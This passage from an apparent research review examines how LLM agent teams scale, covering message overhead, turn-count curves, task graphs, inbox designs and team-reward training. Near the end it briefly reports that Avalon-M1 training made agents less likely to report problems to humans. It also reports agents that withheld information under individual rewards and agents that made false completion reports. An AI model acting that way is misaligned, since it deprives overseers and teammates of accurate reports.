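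One Gemini run shows how willing agents can still interfere with each other. In the first round, all three agents claimed the first task, a function for formatting numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. All three had read the same list and replied at the same moment, so none could see the others' claims. In the guessing game, the group's numbers overshot for a similar reason, but the agents there sent no messages. Here each agent announced its choice, but too late to settle who should do the work.

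Assigning tasks in advance also has a drawback, because the team has to wait for a slow agent to finish its share. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how much longer the slowest agent took in each round than the average one. The median gap was 2.6 seconds with assigned tasks. It was 1.4 seconds when agents claimed their own tasks, because a free agent could then pick up unfinished work. The gap grew with team size in both experiments. Some growth is likely even if every agent is equally fast on average, for the same reason that six agents in MA-Crafter wait longer than three.

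### Idle agents that offer help

Larger teams sent more messages (a correlation of 0.48) and had more rounds in which agents wrote messages without completing anything. In one Gemini run on mixed tasks, 45 percent of the replies did nothing for the work. An idle agent reported in round 15 that it was waiting for tasks, offered in round 25 to take over some of Dev1's, and offered again in round 48. By round 57 it offered only encouragement, writing "I'll stand by and cheer them on!"

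At least some of the offers to help were sensible. The last tasks Dev1 finished included 15 and 20, and in the mixed version tasks 11 to 20 don't depend on any others, so the idle agent could have done both much earlier. But the agents evidently had assigned tasks, with instructions not to claim anyone else's, and they had no action for handing a task over. The exchange stalled because nobody could accept the offer. Deleting these messages would have saved tokens without finishing the job any sooner.

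A Claude agent in a self-organising team of four kept writing for 13 rounds that it was "Still blocked on task-5 (Dev3)" and that the code for the later tasks was ready. The agent was Dev3 itself. Unless the label is a mistake, it was waiting for a task listed under its own name, and none of its teammates got it to act. Mieczkowski and colleagues instead present this as an agent waiting for a slow teammate.

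On serial tasks, where the work had to happen in order, teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on average but were only 1.13 times as fast.

### A curve for the growth of turns

Kim and colleagues tried to express the growth of this overhead as a formula. They counted turns (exchanges in which a model reasons and responds) in five arrangements of agents working on one task. Many turns involve no communication, and message density is the number of messages per turn.

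| Arrangement | Agents | Turns | Message density | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 7.2 | 0 | 46.6% |
| Separate agents, answers combined | 3 | 11.4 | 0 | 37.0% |
| Debate among peers | 3 | 26.1 | 0.41 | 47.7% |
| Workers and an orchestrator | 4 | 27.7 | 0.39 | 46.3% |
| Orchestrator plus peer messages | 4 | 44.3 | 0.24 | 45.2% |

From these averages they derived the number of turns $T$ for a team of $n$:

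$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}.$$

Doubling a team from two agents to four raises the result from 13.2 turns to 36.4, about 2.75 times as many, and raises turns per agent from 6.6 to 9.1. For very large teams, each doubling would multiply the turns by $2^{1.724}$, or about 3.3.

Kim and colleagues based the formula on teams of one, three and four agents, so a team of two falls within the range but wasn't tested. Team size and arrangement also change together, so the curve can't separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more discussion. With three agents, switching from separate work to debate multiplies the turns by 2.3, nearly as much as the formula attributes to doubling the team.

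Kim and colleagues report that the curve explains 97.4 percent of the variation, but this can't be the variation among the five averages in the table. Teams of equal size differ so much that any formula giving one value per team size could explain at most about 72 percent of that variation. The fit must involve some further averaging.

Much of the growth in the count may come from the number of rounds the researchers chose, rather than from agents talking more when they have more teammates. The debating teams had three agents, three rounds and three steps per round, which makes 27 steps, and they averaged 26.1 turns.

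The curve predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, but a straight line through the average at each team size shows that this prediction has little support.

| Team size | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured turns | 7.2 | 18.8 | 36.0 | Not measured |
| Fitted curve | 5.5 | 23.6 | 36.4 | 157 |
| Straight line | 5.6 | 23.7 | 32.7 | 87 |

The line and the curve fit the small teams about equally well, yet they differ by 70 turns at ten agents. Kim and colleagues give a range of 143 to 172 turns, but it reflects only the uncertainty in the exponent and assumes the curve has the right shape. The formula is a fair summary of how many turns these arrangements took, but it is not good evidence about teams of ten.

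It also does not establish the "hard resource ceiling" that Kim and colleagues infer beyond three or four agents. In their separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's peer-to-peer teams did best with fewer.

Agents may also communicate differently in larger teams, and a curve fitted to small teams cannot predict that change. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) counted messages in coding teams without a leader. As team size increased from two agents to eight, the number of messages each agent sent to each teammate fell from about three per run to 1.27. The total number of messages therefore rose about 12-fold, while the number of possible sender-recipient pairs rose 28-fold.

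Beyond eight agents, messages to a single teammate fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run, and messages to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0. The total number sent barely changed, at about 47. But if those figures compare eight agents with sixteen, the average agent went from reading about 15 messages per run to about 33.

### More messages without better results

Message density did not reliably predict performance in the study by Kim and colleagues. After their statistical model accounted for other factors, the estimated effect was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.585). This is limited evidence that density has no effect, because they assigned the same density to every team with the same arrangement, so the model couldn't compare teams that had the same arrangement but different densities.

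A second formula, fitted only to the arrangements in which agents talk, has success rising with the logarithm of message density $c$:

$$S = 0.73 + 0.28\ln c.$$

This predicts a success rate of 33 percent for the teams that combined an orchestrator with peer messages, well below the 45.2 percent they achieved. Because there are only three arrangements to compare, neither result can show how much a team should communicate.

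*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) tested messages more directly by giving every agent in a coding team a tool for writing to any other. The teams ran on three models, which were, from strongest to weakest, Sol, Terra and Luna. With minimal instructions, teams on all three models sent seven to nine messages per task, though Sol's messages contained 3.4 times as much text as Luna's. Sol's and Terra's teams did about as well as they had without the tool, while Luna's scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower.

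Worker agents rarely wrote to each other, even when instructed to collaborate. Under more detailed instructions, 84 percent of the messages in Sol's teams went from a worker to the lead. Most were status reports, even though the lead received the outcome of each worker's task without them.

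## Teams that gain from more agents and more messages

A message is more useful than a status report if it contains a discovery that would take the recipient hours to make. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested how much such messages help by comparing communicating teams with the same number of agents working alone.

### Discoveries in unfamiliar games

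The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small grid games without instructions. Each game has six to ten levels, and the player has to work out the rules, goal and controls by playing. Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and played its own copy of the game. Teammates shared a log but had no leader or assigned roles. Their prompt instructions were to try different approaches, post findings with evidence, and switch to a teammate's approach only if it had clearly better results.

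A group solved a game if any of its agents cleared every level, so teams and independent agents benefited equally from having several attempts. The table gives the average success rate over 25 games.

| Group | Games solved |
|---|---|
| 3 independent agents | 1.4% |
| Team of 3 | 4.6% |
| 13 independent agents | 4.7% |
| 5 independent agents | 2.2% |
| Team of 5 | 8.0% |
| 33 independent agents | 8.1% |

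A team of three therefore matched about 4.3 times as many independent agents, and a team of five matched about 6.6 times as many. The advantage grew with team size, whereas a general rule that larger teams coordinate worse would predict that it shrinks.

The size of the advantage is much less certain than its existence, because teams of five ever solved only four of the 25 games. In one of these, LP85, they succeeded in 65 percent of runs, while single agents failed in all 64 attempts. In two others, single agents succeeded once in 64 attempts. If $s$ of $N$ single attempts succeed, Park and colleagues calculate the success rate of $k$ independent agents as

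$$1-\binom{N-s}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k},$$

which for one success in 64 is simply $k/64$. Thirty-three agents then have a 52 percent chance in each of those two games, well above the team's 15 and 20 percent. A team of five was worth only about ten to thirteen independent agents there, but no number of the agents tested would have matched it on LP85. Without those two single successes, even all 64 independent agents would have averaged 4 percent, half the team's rate. The multiplier of 6.6 could easily have come out much larger.

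Teams also need a large enough token budget to benefit from communication. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, independent agents were ahead. By the end, teams had used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but independent agents would have needed 4.9 times as many tokens as a team of five to match its results.

Park and colleagues varied the number of actions allowed in LP85 and one other game where communication helped. When five teammates had to share the actions normally allowed to one agent, they never got past the first level of LP85 or the third level of the other game, and they did worse than a single agent with the same total. Giving one agent five times the usual actions didn't make up for the lack of teammates. It never finished the other game, and its success on LP85 peaked at 10 percent. Agents evidently need enough actions to discover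 something before they can share it.

Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now solve these games easily, so they have little to gain from teammates on this benchmark. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help less when a single agent already does well. Much larger groups have also produced notable results, including one on the Navier–Stokes equations from roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents, but the controlled comparison on ARC-AGI-3 only covers teams of up to five.

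### Why sharing progress saves time

Suppose a task needs two breakthroughs. Agent A would take one hour to find the first and nine to find the second, while agent B would take eight and two. Each would need ten hours alone. If A shares the first breakthrough after one hour, B can find the second in two more, and the team finishes in three hours.

In general, let $X_{ij}$ be the time agent $i$ needs for breakthrough $j$. With $k$ agents and $m$ breakthroughs, the finishing times are

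$$T_{\text{alone}}=\min_i\sum_{j=1}^{m}X_{ij},\qquad T_{\text{team}}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i X_{ij}.$$

A team can finish quickly if a different agent is fast at each stage, whereas independent agents need a single agent to be fast at every stage. If each agent's search has a constant chance of success per hour and takes $1/\lambda$ hours on average, a team of $k$ agents finishes $m$ stages in an average of $m/(k\lambda)$ hours, so doubling the team halves the average time.

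The model assumes that sharing takes no time and that agents keep searching independently afterwards. If ten agents copy one another's approach, they may search no faster than one. This is a risk with identical agents. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a software project at once, 18 chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work on the code. Park and colleagues reduced the risk by telling each agent to claim a distinct approach and to keep at least one difference after adopting a teammate's approach.

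In their shape-packing task, for example, agents had to write a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle, and could have it scored as often as they liked. One agent suggested placing each piece where it touches the most pieces already packed, but its own version was slow. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the message, without reading the code, and made it fast enough for a thorough search. A third also counted contact with the rectangle's edges. The team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best single agent and 0.894 for the best earlier result.

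The comparison matches total effort, with 20 teams of three and 60 single agents running for three hours each. But Park and colleagues compare only the best run of each kind, which shows what a team can discover but gives little evidence about how a typical team performs. In another task, a team of four agents compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes. The best human solution was 2,461 bytes.

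The two formulas give the same time when there is only one breakthrough to make, or when agents can't tell whether they have made one. This may explain the result on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks whose official tests run only after the agents finish. Teams of two solved 60.7 percent of the tasks, compared with 62.4 percent for two independent agents. The difference is less than two tasks, and the scoring favoured the independent agents, who needed only one of their two solutions to be right, while the team had to submit a single solution. Communication didn't clearly hurt performance, but it no longer gave a large advantage.

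### Finding software flaws and building a game

Anthropic used a much larger team to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Its 45 agents had a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

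The team found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3.2. But the independent agents were confined to the core code, while the team could search anywhere, and roughly half of its findings came from outside the core. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. Most of the apparent gain therefore came with the freedom to choose where to search. Independent agents with the same freedom might have found many of the same flaws, but Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

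Forty-five agents worked together without an obvious loss of efficiency. They built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. An agent that overlooks a flaw doesn't damage a teammate's work, so the search can tolerate a lot of poor coordination.

Poor coordination did much more harm in Anthropic's second project. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, in which one agent's code often depends on another's. As teams grew, the share of proposed changes that made it into the game fell, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, those two models proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but most were abandoned because of conflicts.

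Newer models merged most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by keeping each agent to its own files. Sonnet 5's agents often edited one another's files and still merged most of their changes, so large teams can work on connected code without abandoning most of it. But every model produced poor games, so a high share of merged changes doesn't mean that the parts form a good whole.

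### Household tasks with one to five agents

Adding agents can help up to a point and then hurt. In *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to find objects in a simulated apartment and put them where they belonged, for example to set a dinner table. All agents had the same goal, and each could send a message to everyone before each action. The team had 60 actions in total, however many agents it had, so each member of a team of five had only 12.

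The table gives the percentage of 96 tasks that teams completed with two sizes of the model Qwen3-VL.

| Agents | 32B, with messages | 32B, silent | 8B, with messages | 8B, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 58 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 80 | 58 | 46 | 27 |
| 3 | 83 | 50 | 52 | 40 |
| 4 | 84 | 47 | 47 | 32 |
| 5 | 74 | Not tested | 46 | Not tested |

When agents using the larger model could exchange messages, four completed far more tasks than one, although they had no more actions in total. Without messages, adding agents didn't help. The loss from removing messages grew from 22 percentage points with two agents to 38 with four for the larger model, but fell from 19 to 15 for the smaller one. The results therefore support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that communication matters more as teams grow only for the larger model.

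With the larger model, teams of five completed ten fewer tasks than teams of four. Part of the drop could be chance, and part could come from the cap on actions, since an agent with 12 actions has little room for wasted trips. Agents also interfered with each other. In the logs, the rate at which several agents tried to grab the same object reached 57.4 percent in teams of five.

Messages used tokens but none of the 60 actions. That may be why they helped here, whereas they often lowered the scores of the crafting teams in *COOP²*, where conversations used up playing time.

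In a second version of the tasks, each agent could enter only some of the rooms, so two agents had to meet to hand over objects. Removing messages lowered the success rate from 82 to 18 percent for the model Gemma4-31B, and from 62 to 6 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. Independent subtasks make it easier to use more agents, but messages can be most valuable when agents depend on each other. For example, an agent that can't enter the kitchen has to tell its teammate what to bring and where to meet.

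### A hundred agents, each with part of the data

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) spreads the data for one problem over 2 to 100 agents. An easy task might be to find the largest number in all the agents' lists, and a hard one might be to sort all the lists into one. Every agent must submit the answer to the whole problem. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of three models, averaged over 30 tasks and three ways of communicating.

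| Agents | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with the right answer | 61% | 49% | 40% | 34% | 19% | 18% |
| Messages from each agent to each teammate | 2.80 | 1.94 | 1.19 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Messages sent per agent | 2.8 | 7.8 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 12.3 | 13.9 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the second row, which shows communication becoming sparser as teams grow. But messages per agent, shown in the third row, rise almost fivefold up to 20 agents and then level off. The third row is the second multiplied by the number of teammates. These figures cover a whole run, so they don't give the message rate per round.

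The results show that agents don't always send more messages when they have more teammates. When teams grew from 20 agents to 100, the number of possible pairs rose about 26-fold, but messages per agent stayed about the same with DeepSeek, so the total grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. With GPT-OSS-120B, however, messages per agent kept rising beyond 20 agents, from about 17 to 24.

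Larger teams succeed less often partly because their problems are harder, since each added agent brings more data. A single GPT-OSS agent with all the data solved about 89 percent of the problems sized for two agents, but only 14 percent of those sized for a hundred.

Liu and colleagues calculate what share of this single-agent performance the teams lost, and find that it generally rises with team size. However, the team results in that comparison don't match their overall results for the same model. For example, pairs succeed 62 percent of the time in the comparison but 34 percent in the overall results. Using the overall results, the loss is about 61 percent for pairs, as high as 83 percent for teams of intermediate size, and about 56 percent for teams of a hundred. Splitting the data clearly hurts this model at every team size, but these figures don't establish that the damage grows steadily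 as teams get larger.

The logs show what went wrong in about 300 runs. In 37 percent, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough teammates. One agent on a team of a hundred had contacted only 28 others. In 30 percent, agents on the same team submitted different answers, and in 29 percent, agents had received all the data but calculated the result incorrectly. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

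The most common problem was that agents stopped gathering information too early. Liu and colleagues describe the main weakness as a failure to combine information that agents have already gathered, which fits the calculation errors better. Checking that every teammate has reported would address the early stopping without requiring better reasoning. It wouldn't help an agent that has too much to combine, and on the hardest tasks, teams did worse when one agent took on the job of collecting everything.

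### Which extra workers help a coding team

Extra agents can also be useful when they hardly talk to each other. The teams in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* had to rebuild a program that they could run but whose code they couldn't see. A Sol agent led 2 to 16 workers that ran on Luna, a cheaper model. Depending on the version, the workers explored the original program, wrote the new code or tested it.

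Exploring workers continued to help as the team grew, raising the score by 2.2 points as their number rose from two to sixteen. Each ran the original program about seven times regardless of team size, so a larger team gave the lead more information. The workers' reports grew from 17,000 to 75,000 characters.

Having more than four workers write or test code brought no further improvement. As workers were added, their assignments became smaller and more of the code came from the weaker model. Conflicts were not the reason, since the code-writing workers almost never edited the same file. The lead ran the original program only five or six times for its final check, whether it had to combine two parts or sixteen.

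The separate test of messages had at most five workers. As before, most messages went to the lead and the teams scored no higher. Sol's lead answered 74 percent of its workers' questions, most often about where to find the original program after a worker had overwritten the shared copy. Telling workers where to find it was useful, but only repaired a problem that working side by side had created. In the teams with Luna workers, leads answered 9 to 20 percent of questions, and about half of the workers' messages failed to send, usually because of a wrong recipient or a mistake in the tool call. That probably contributed to the lower scores of all-Luna teams.

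### When a finding is worth sending to everyone

A simple calculation shows why the same habit of sharing can help one large team and burden another. Suppose an agent spends $w$ steps writing a finding to its $n-1$ teammates, and each spends $r$ steps reading it. With probability $p$, the finding saves a given reader $s$ steps. The team's net gain is

$$(n-1)(ps-r)-w.$$

Take $w=1$, $r=0.2$ and $s=5$. If every teammate can use the finding ($p=1$), the message saves a team of four 13.4 steps and a team of sixteen 71. If only one teammate can use it, then $p=1/(n-1)$ and the gain becomes

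$$s-(n-1)r-w.$$

It falls from 3.4 steps in the team of four to 1 in the team of sixteen, and is negative from 22 agents on.

The agents in ARC-AGI-3 are close to the first case, because they all play the same game and a rule that one discovers helps the rest. They can test the rule by playing. In ordinary projects, a finding may go out of date when a teammate changes the code, which lowers $p$. A false finding makes $s$ negative. In *MECoBench*, agents wrongly announced that a task was complete in only 1 to 1.5 percent of cases, but success was far lower in those because whole teams stopped early.

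When agents have their own tasks, many messages concern a request that only one teammate can fulfil, which is the second case. Even then, some facts are useful to everyone, such as the size of a shared budget. But the formula assumes that agents act on what they read. In the compute-budget teams that Paliskara and colleagues tested, the share of agents that acted fell sharply as teams grew.

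## Changing the message channel, the division of work or the training

Explicit rules for sharing, small payments and team leads each helped some of the teams described so far. Researchers have also tried changing how messages reach an agent, how a team divides its work and what a model learns in training.

### Letting agents choose what to read

Most agent software pushes each message into the recipient's history when it arrives. Sreedhar and colleagues compared this with an inbox, where messages wait outside the history until the recipient picks some of them. At step $t$, an agent applies a reading rule $R$ to the waiting messages $Q^t$, and a memory rule $M$ to what it has just read and what it already keeps:

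$$A^t=R(Q^t),\quad |A^t|\le b,\qquad K^{t+1}=M(K^t\cup A^t),\quad \ell(K^{t+1})\le C.$$

An agent reads at most $b$ messages per step and keeps at most $C$ tokens. When messages are pushed to it, it reads them in order of arrival and forgets the oldest first.

When the agent organising 20 meetings had a short memory and forgot the oldest messages first, 97 percent of its proposals repeated times that had already been rejected. The share fell to 80 percent when it kept whole conversations instead, and to 58 percent when the model chose which conversations to keep. The inbox therefore reduced the damage from a short memory, but the agent still repeated rejected times far more often than it did with a full history.

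Sreedhar and colleagues also varied the number of invitees from two to twelve. At every size, an agent that kept all replies did almost as well as one that received only the relevant conversation, though it read three to eight times as many tokens. They conclude that the number of negotiations an agent runs at once matters more than group size. When agents have their own tasks, however, that number probably grows with the group, because each new teammate brings requests of its own.

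An agent that receives invitations must avoid promising the same hour twice. Even with all its earlier replies in view, the agent offered an already promised hour in 60 to 69 percent of cases. A short list of promised hours reduced this to 28 percent when the agent had 20 invitations. The list improves the promise step of a help exchange, since an agent can't keep two promises for the same hour.

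The reading rules affect whether a request gets an answer. In one test, an agent received 32 messages and had to answer one of them with the correct yes or no. Some senders attached a refundable deposit, which they lost if the agent didn't read and answer the message.

| What the agent reads | Found the relevant message | Right answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 messages | 100% | 93% | 740 |
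| The 4 newest | 9% | 52% | 500 |
| 4 messages, those with deposits first | 39% | 68% | 434 |
| 16 messages, those with deposits first | 100% | 98% | 371 |
| 4 messages the model chooses | 77% | 93% | 1,177 |
| Only the relevant message | 100% | 93% | 249 |

An unread message counted as a "no", which was right about half the time, so 52 percent is close to guessing. Letting the model choose which messages to read from one-line previews worked well but used 59 percent more tokens than reading everything. Choosing saves no tokens when messages are this short and the model can handle all of them. Choosing makes more sense for weaker models, because 32 extra messages reduced the accuracy of gpt-5.4-mini from 93 to 77 percent, while the larger models showed no comparable loss.

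Deposits were cheap and effective only when they separated useful messages from the rest. A spammer who paid twice the required deposit kept the agent from reading any genuine requests.

An inbox also helps less when requests pass through several agents. In a network of 1,005 agents, half of them put messages with deposits first and the rest read in order of arrival, under heavy spam. Direct requests reached 42 percent as many suitable agents as they did when everyone used the inbox, but forwarded requests reached only 5 percent as many. A successful forwarded request passed through 3.7 agents on average. If each had an even chance of using the inbox, about

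$$0.5^{3.7}\approx 8\%$$

of the requests would get through, which is close to the measured loss.

The tests with up to 16,000 agents are less informative than their size suggests. The inbox found about 60 percent of the suitable agents and pushing found none, but the researchers had set the amount of spam high enough to make pushing fail. Agents with identical inputs also shared one answer, so a run with 16,000 agents needed only 6 to 23 model calls.

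### Ending the conversation

In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, how long agents kept exchanging pleasantries after a booking depended heavily on the model. When GPT-5.4 acted for both the student and the professor, the agents sent an average of 162 messages. Replacing only the professor's model with Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the average to 19. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents with access to email and Discord also fall into conversations that use up resources.

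These loops start after the help exchange is complete. The two GPT-5.4 agents booked the meeting in all ten runs, so the extra messages wasted tokens but didn't prevent the booking. Group meetings, where a professor's agent had to find one time for several teaching assistants, went much worse. The table shows results with five teaching assistants.

| How the agents communicate | GPT-5.4 only: success | Messages | Opus 4.8 organises: success | Messages |
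|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privately, with a separate history for each colleague | 30% | 242 | 0% | 126 |
| Privately, with one history for all colleagues | 50% | 237 | 90% | 204 |
| In a group conversation | 60% | 10 | 80% | 46 |

With separate histories, the organiser's agent couldn't see one assistant's reply while writing to another. Opus usually asked everyone for their free hours but then couldn't combine the answers. A single history fixed this last step, where an agent uses the help it has received.

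Group conversations reduced the number of messages about 24-fold for the GPT-5.4 teams and 4-fold for the teams that Opus organised. Since one group message can replace five private ones, the 4-fold reduction may not reflect any change in behaviour. The larger reduction suggests that the GPT-5.4 agents also stopped sending most of their acknowledgments. The differences in success between one history and a group conversation are too small to interpret with ten runs each. Agents in the group conversation still talked over each other, because each began its reply before seeing the latest message.

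The social harness itself is an untested proposal for five layers of software that would verify agents' identities, order messages, screen them, enforce shared rules and punish misconduct. A scheduling rule could state when the conversation ends after a booking. To prevent simultaneous replies, the software would call a model only after the group had settled who speaks next. Agents would then have to wait their turn, and waiting took up much of the chain teams' playing time in *COOP²*. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* leaves open how much overhead the harness would add.

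### A shared record of who does what

A team can also avoid messages by writing down its division of work. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) gave teams a graph in which each node is a task and each arrow runs from a task to one that depends on it. The tasks that agents can start in round $t$ are

$$F_t=\{v:\ v \text{ is pending and every task it depends on is done}\}.$$

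A lead draws up the first version of the graph. Each round then has four steps:

1. The software warns the lead about any worker that has done nothing for four rounds.
2. It works out which tasks are ready and activates at most one idle worker for each.
3. The agents work in parallel. Idle workers can claim ready tasks, and any agent can add a task that it discovers.
4. The software updates the graph and stops the run if every task is done.

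If two workers claim the same task, the software accepts the claim it processes first and rejects the other. This would have prevented the collision described earlier, in which three Gemini agents all claimed one function. The lead can also release a stalled task so that another worker can take it, or ask for a check of finished work.

The researchers compared teams of five on data analysis, debugging and extending a code library, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The token and time figures cover only successful runs.

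| Measure | Adaptive graph | Graph fixed at the start | Leader, no graph | Peer-to-peer team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80% | 58% | 70% | 74% |
| Tokens | 148,000 | 297,000 | 379,000 | 419,000 |
| Minutes | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Messages | 20.4 | Not reported | 31.4 | 34.8 |
| Times agents overwrote a teammate's work | 4.3 | Not reported | 22.8 | 35.4 |

Teams with the adaptive graph scored higher on average than peer-to-peer teams, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.16). Agents in the graph teams were active in 49 percent of rounds, while peer-to-peer agents ran in every round. Running agents less often could by itself roughly halve the number of tokens. The graph teams also had a lead agent, shorter histories for each worker and explicit advice on splitting up work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the graph's effect.

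Planning took 14.5 seconds on average. The lead was active in 31 percent of rounds, compared with 15 percent when the graph was fixed, but runs took about 10 rounds instead of 16. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues warn that planning may not be worthwhile for short tasks that one agent could do.

The graph mainly fixes the answer and delivery steps. A claim works as a commitment that the lead can track, and if the worker doesn't keep it, the team can recover by releasing the task. Leads released tasks in 36 percent of runs. But the warning depends on inactivity, so a worker that stays busy without finishing may not trigger it. Workers also mark their own tasks as done, and leads requested a check in only 19 percent of runs, so a false report could still go unnoticed.

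Two related systems add stricter commitments. In *CoAct*, agents write short notes to a shared memory and must agree before changing anything they share. They did better than agents in free discussion and used their tokens more efficiently, but adding agents beyond a small team didn't always help. Agents in *GenCoord* (2026) commit to a sequence of skills that software can execute, so one can check whether they kept the commitment and whether keeping it completed the task.

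### Settling conflicts without negotiation

Agents that know the same facts may not need to discuss who should act. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) placed two to six agents on a grid with one goal per agent. Each agent had to reach a different goal, and the team finished when the last agent arrived.

The agents ranked the goals and exchanged their rankings once. If several wanted the same goal, each separately named the agent that should have it. If they all named the same agent, the others moved on to their next choice. If they disagreed, they waited a step and tried again. After a second disagreement, the software picked a winner at random.

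Suppose agent A is 3 steps from the contested goal and 5 from its alternative, while agent B is 4 steps from the contested goal and 8 from its alternative. If A gets the contested goal, B arrives last, after 8 steps. If B gets it, A arrives last, after 5 steps, so both agents should name B.

Five of the seven models agreed in the first round in more than 90 percent of their conflicts. Gemma 4 12B did best, with 99.0 percent. Llama 3.1 8B agreed in only 60.6 percent, not far above the 50 percent that two agents would reach by tossing coins.

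All the agents in a team ran on the same model and saw nearly identical prompts. In the guessing game, such similarity made agents overshoot together, but here it helps, because they succeed by giving the same answer. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test teams that mix models. They also don't report agreement by the number of agents in a conflict, and 82 percent of the 8,511 conflicts involved only two. If two agents agree 90 percent of the time because each names the usual winner with a probability of 0.947, six agents would all name that winner only about

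$$0.947^6\approx 72\%$$

of the time.

A fixed rule that the agent with the lowest number wins would produce agreement every time. The models chose better winners than this rule would have, so teams finished 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner on average, depending on the model. The two Gemma models came within 0.6 steps of the best possible assignment. But every agent knew all the distances, so a short program could also have calculated the best winner of each conflict.

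This procedure lets the agents settle who gives way without a request or an answer. It wouldn't help an agent that needs something only a teammate knows.

### Training on a team reward

The remedies so far leave the model unchanged. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained small models to decide for themselves when to send and read messages. In one task, each of four agents holds a number, and the team succeeds if at least one agent submits the full list in order. The team's reward is

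$$R=S\left(1-0.25\,\frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{tokens allowed}}\right),$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A team that succeeds with half its tokens therefore earns 0.875.

Eight teams attempt each problem, and each team's reward is compared with the average of the eight. Training then makes everything the above-average teams wrote more likely and everything the below-average teams wrote less likely, regardless of which agent deserves the credit. In a second version, each agent earns a reward only if its own list is correct.

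Before training, teams succeeded 1.6 percent of the time. Training on the team reward raised this to 93 percent, compared with 13 percent for the individual reward and 35 percent for a model trained to imitate successful teams.

An agent's number is useful only to its teammates, so the individual reward gives the agent no reason to send it. Late in that training, agents that never sent a message were correct 5.6 percent of the time, versus 1.8 percent for those that did. This makes sense because if only one agent withholds its number, only that agent can complete the list. The training reinforced this silence even though the silent agent's team did worse.

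A teammate's message interrupted some agents in their first turn. These agents were more likely than the others never to send a message, and the gap widened during training on the individual reward. Late in that training, 54 percent of the interrupted agents never sent a message, compared with 16 percent of the others. Training on the team reward removed the problem by making agents faster. Their typical first thought shrank from at least 700 words to 65, so every agent sent its number before a notification could arrive. By the end, teams sent about one message per agent, addressed to everyone.

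Training therefore taught the agents to avoid being interrupted, and we don't know whether it also taught them to cope with interruptions. In longer projects, an agent can't send everything useful before the first message arrives.

The team reward helped mainly by getting agents to send their messages. Under the individual reward, 74 percent of failed teams included an agent that never sent a message. Under the team reward, only 13 percent of failed teams did, while 71 percent included an agent that received every number but submitted a wrong answer. What the agents learned carried over only partly to larger teams. The reported differences between the training methods imply a success rate of about 55 percent with eight agents and 18 percent with twelve, and all the methods struggled with sixteen.

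In a second task, agents searched a maze that any of them could solve alone. Teams trained on the team reward solved 90 percent of the mazes, compared with 70 percent for teams trained without messages and 80 percent when four separately trained agents each made an attempt. Training on the individual reward worked as well as training on the team reward.

False reports remained a problem in the maze. In 32 percent of failed teams, an agent had read a report that wrongly ruled out the branch with the exit. Training reduced the share of teams in which this happened only slightly, from 12 to 10 percent.

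Training on the number task took 200 rounds of 256 teams each and used four graphics processors. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once. Their models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models might learn different behavior.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model with a shared reward. A lead agent hires up to eight specialists, who choose whether to receive a channel's messages in full, as previews or not at all. Messages never interrupt work in progress. Agents offered each other more help as training went on, and teams of nine outscored a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, averaging 3.6 points higher across all 16. The same arrangement lowered the scores of two models without this training on 12 of the 16, which suggests that a model may have to learn how to use a team.

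Most of the improvement came from using more tokens, since a single agent that could think for longer achieved about four fifths of it. The team's main advantage was speed, as it reached similar scores in about a third of the calculated time. Training also had the worrying side effect of making agents less likely to report problems to humans in two of three test scenarios.

### When the agents' interests conflict

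Most of these tests gave the agents a common goal. The task-graph teams shared one score, and the agents on the grid shared one payoff. Sreedhar and colleagues gave agents private calendars and budgets, but they measured errors and missed requests, not whose interests prevailed.

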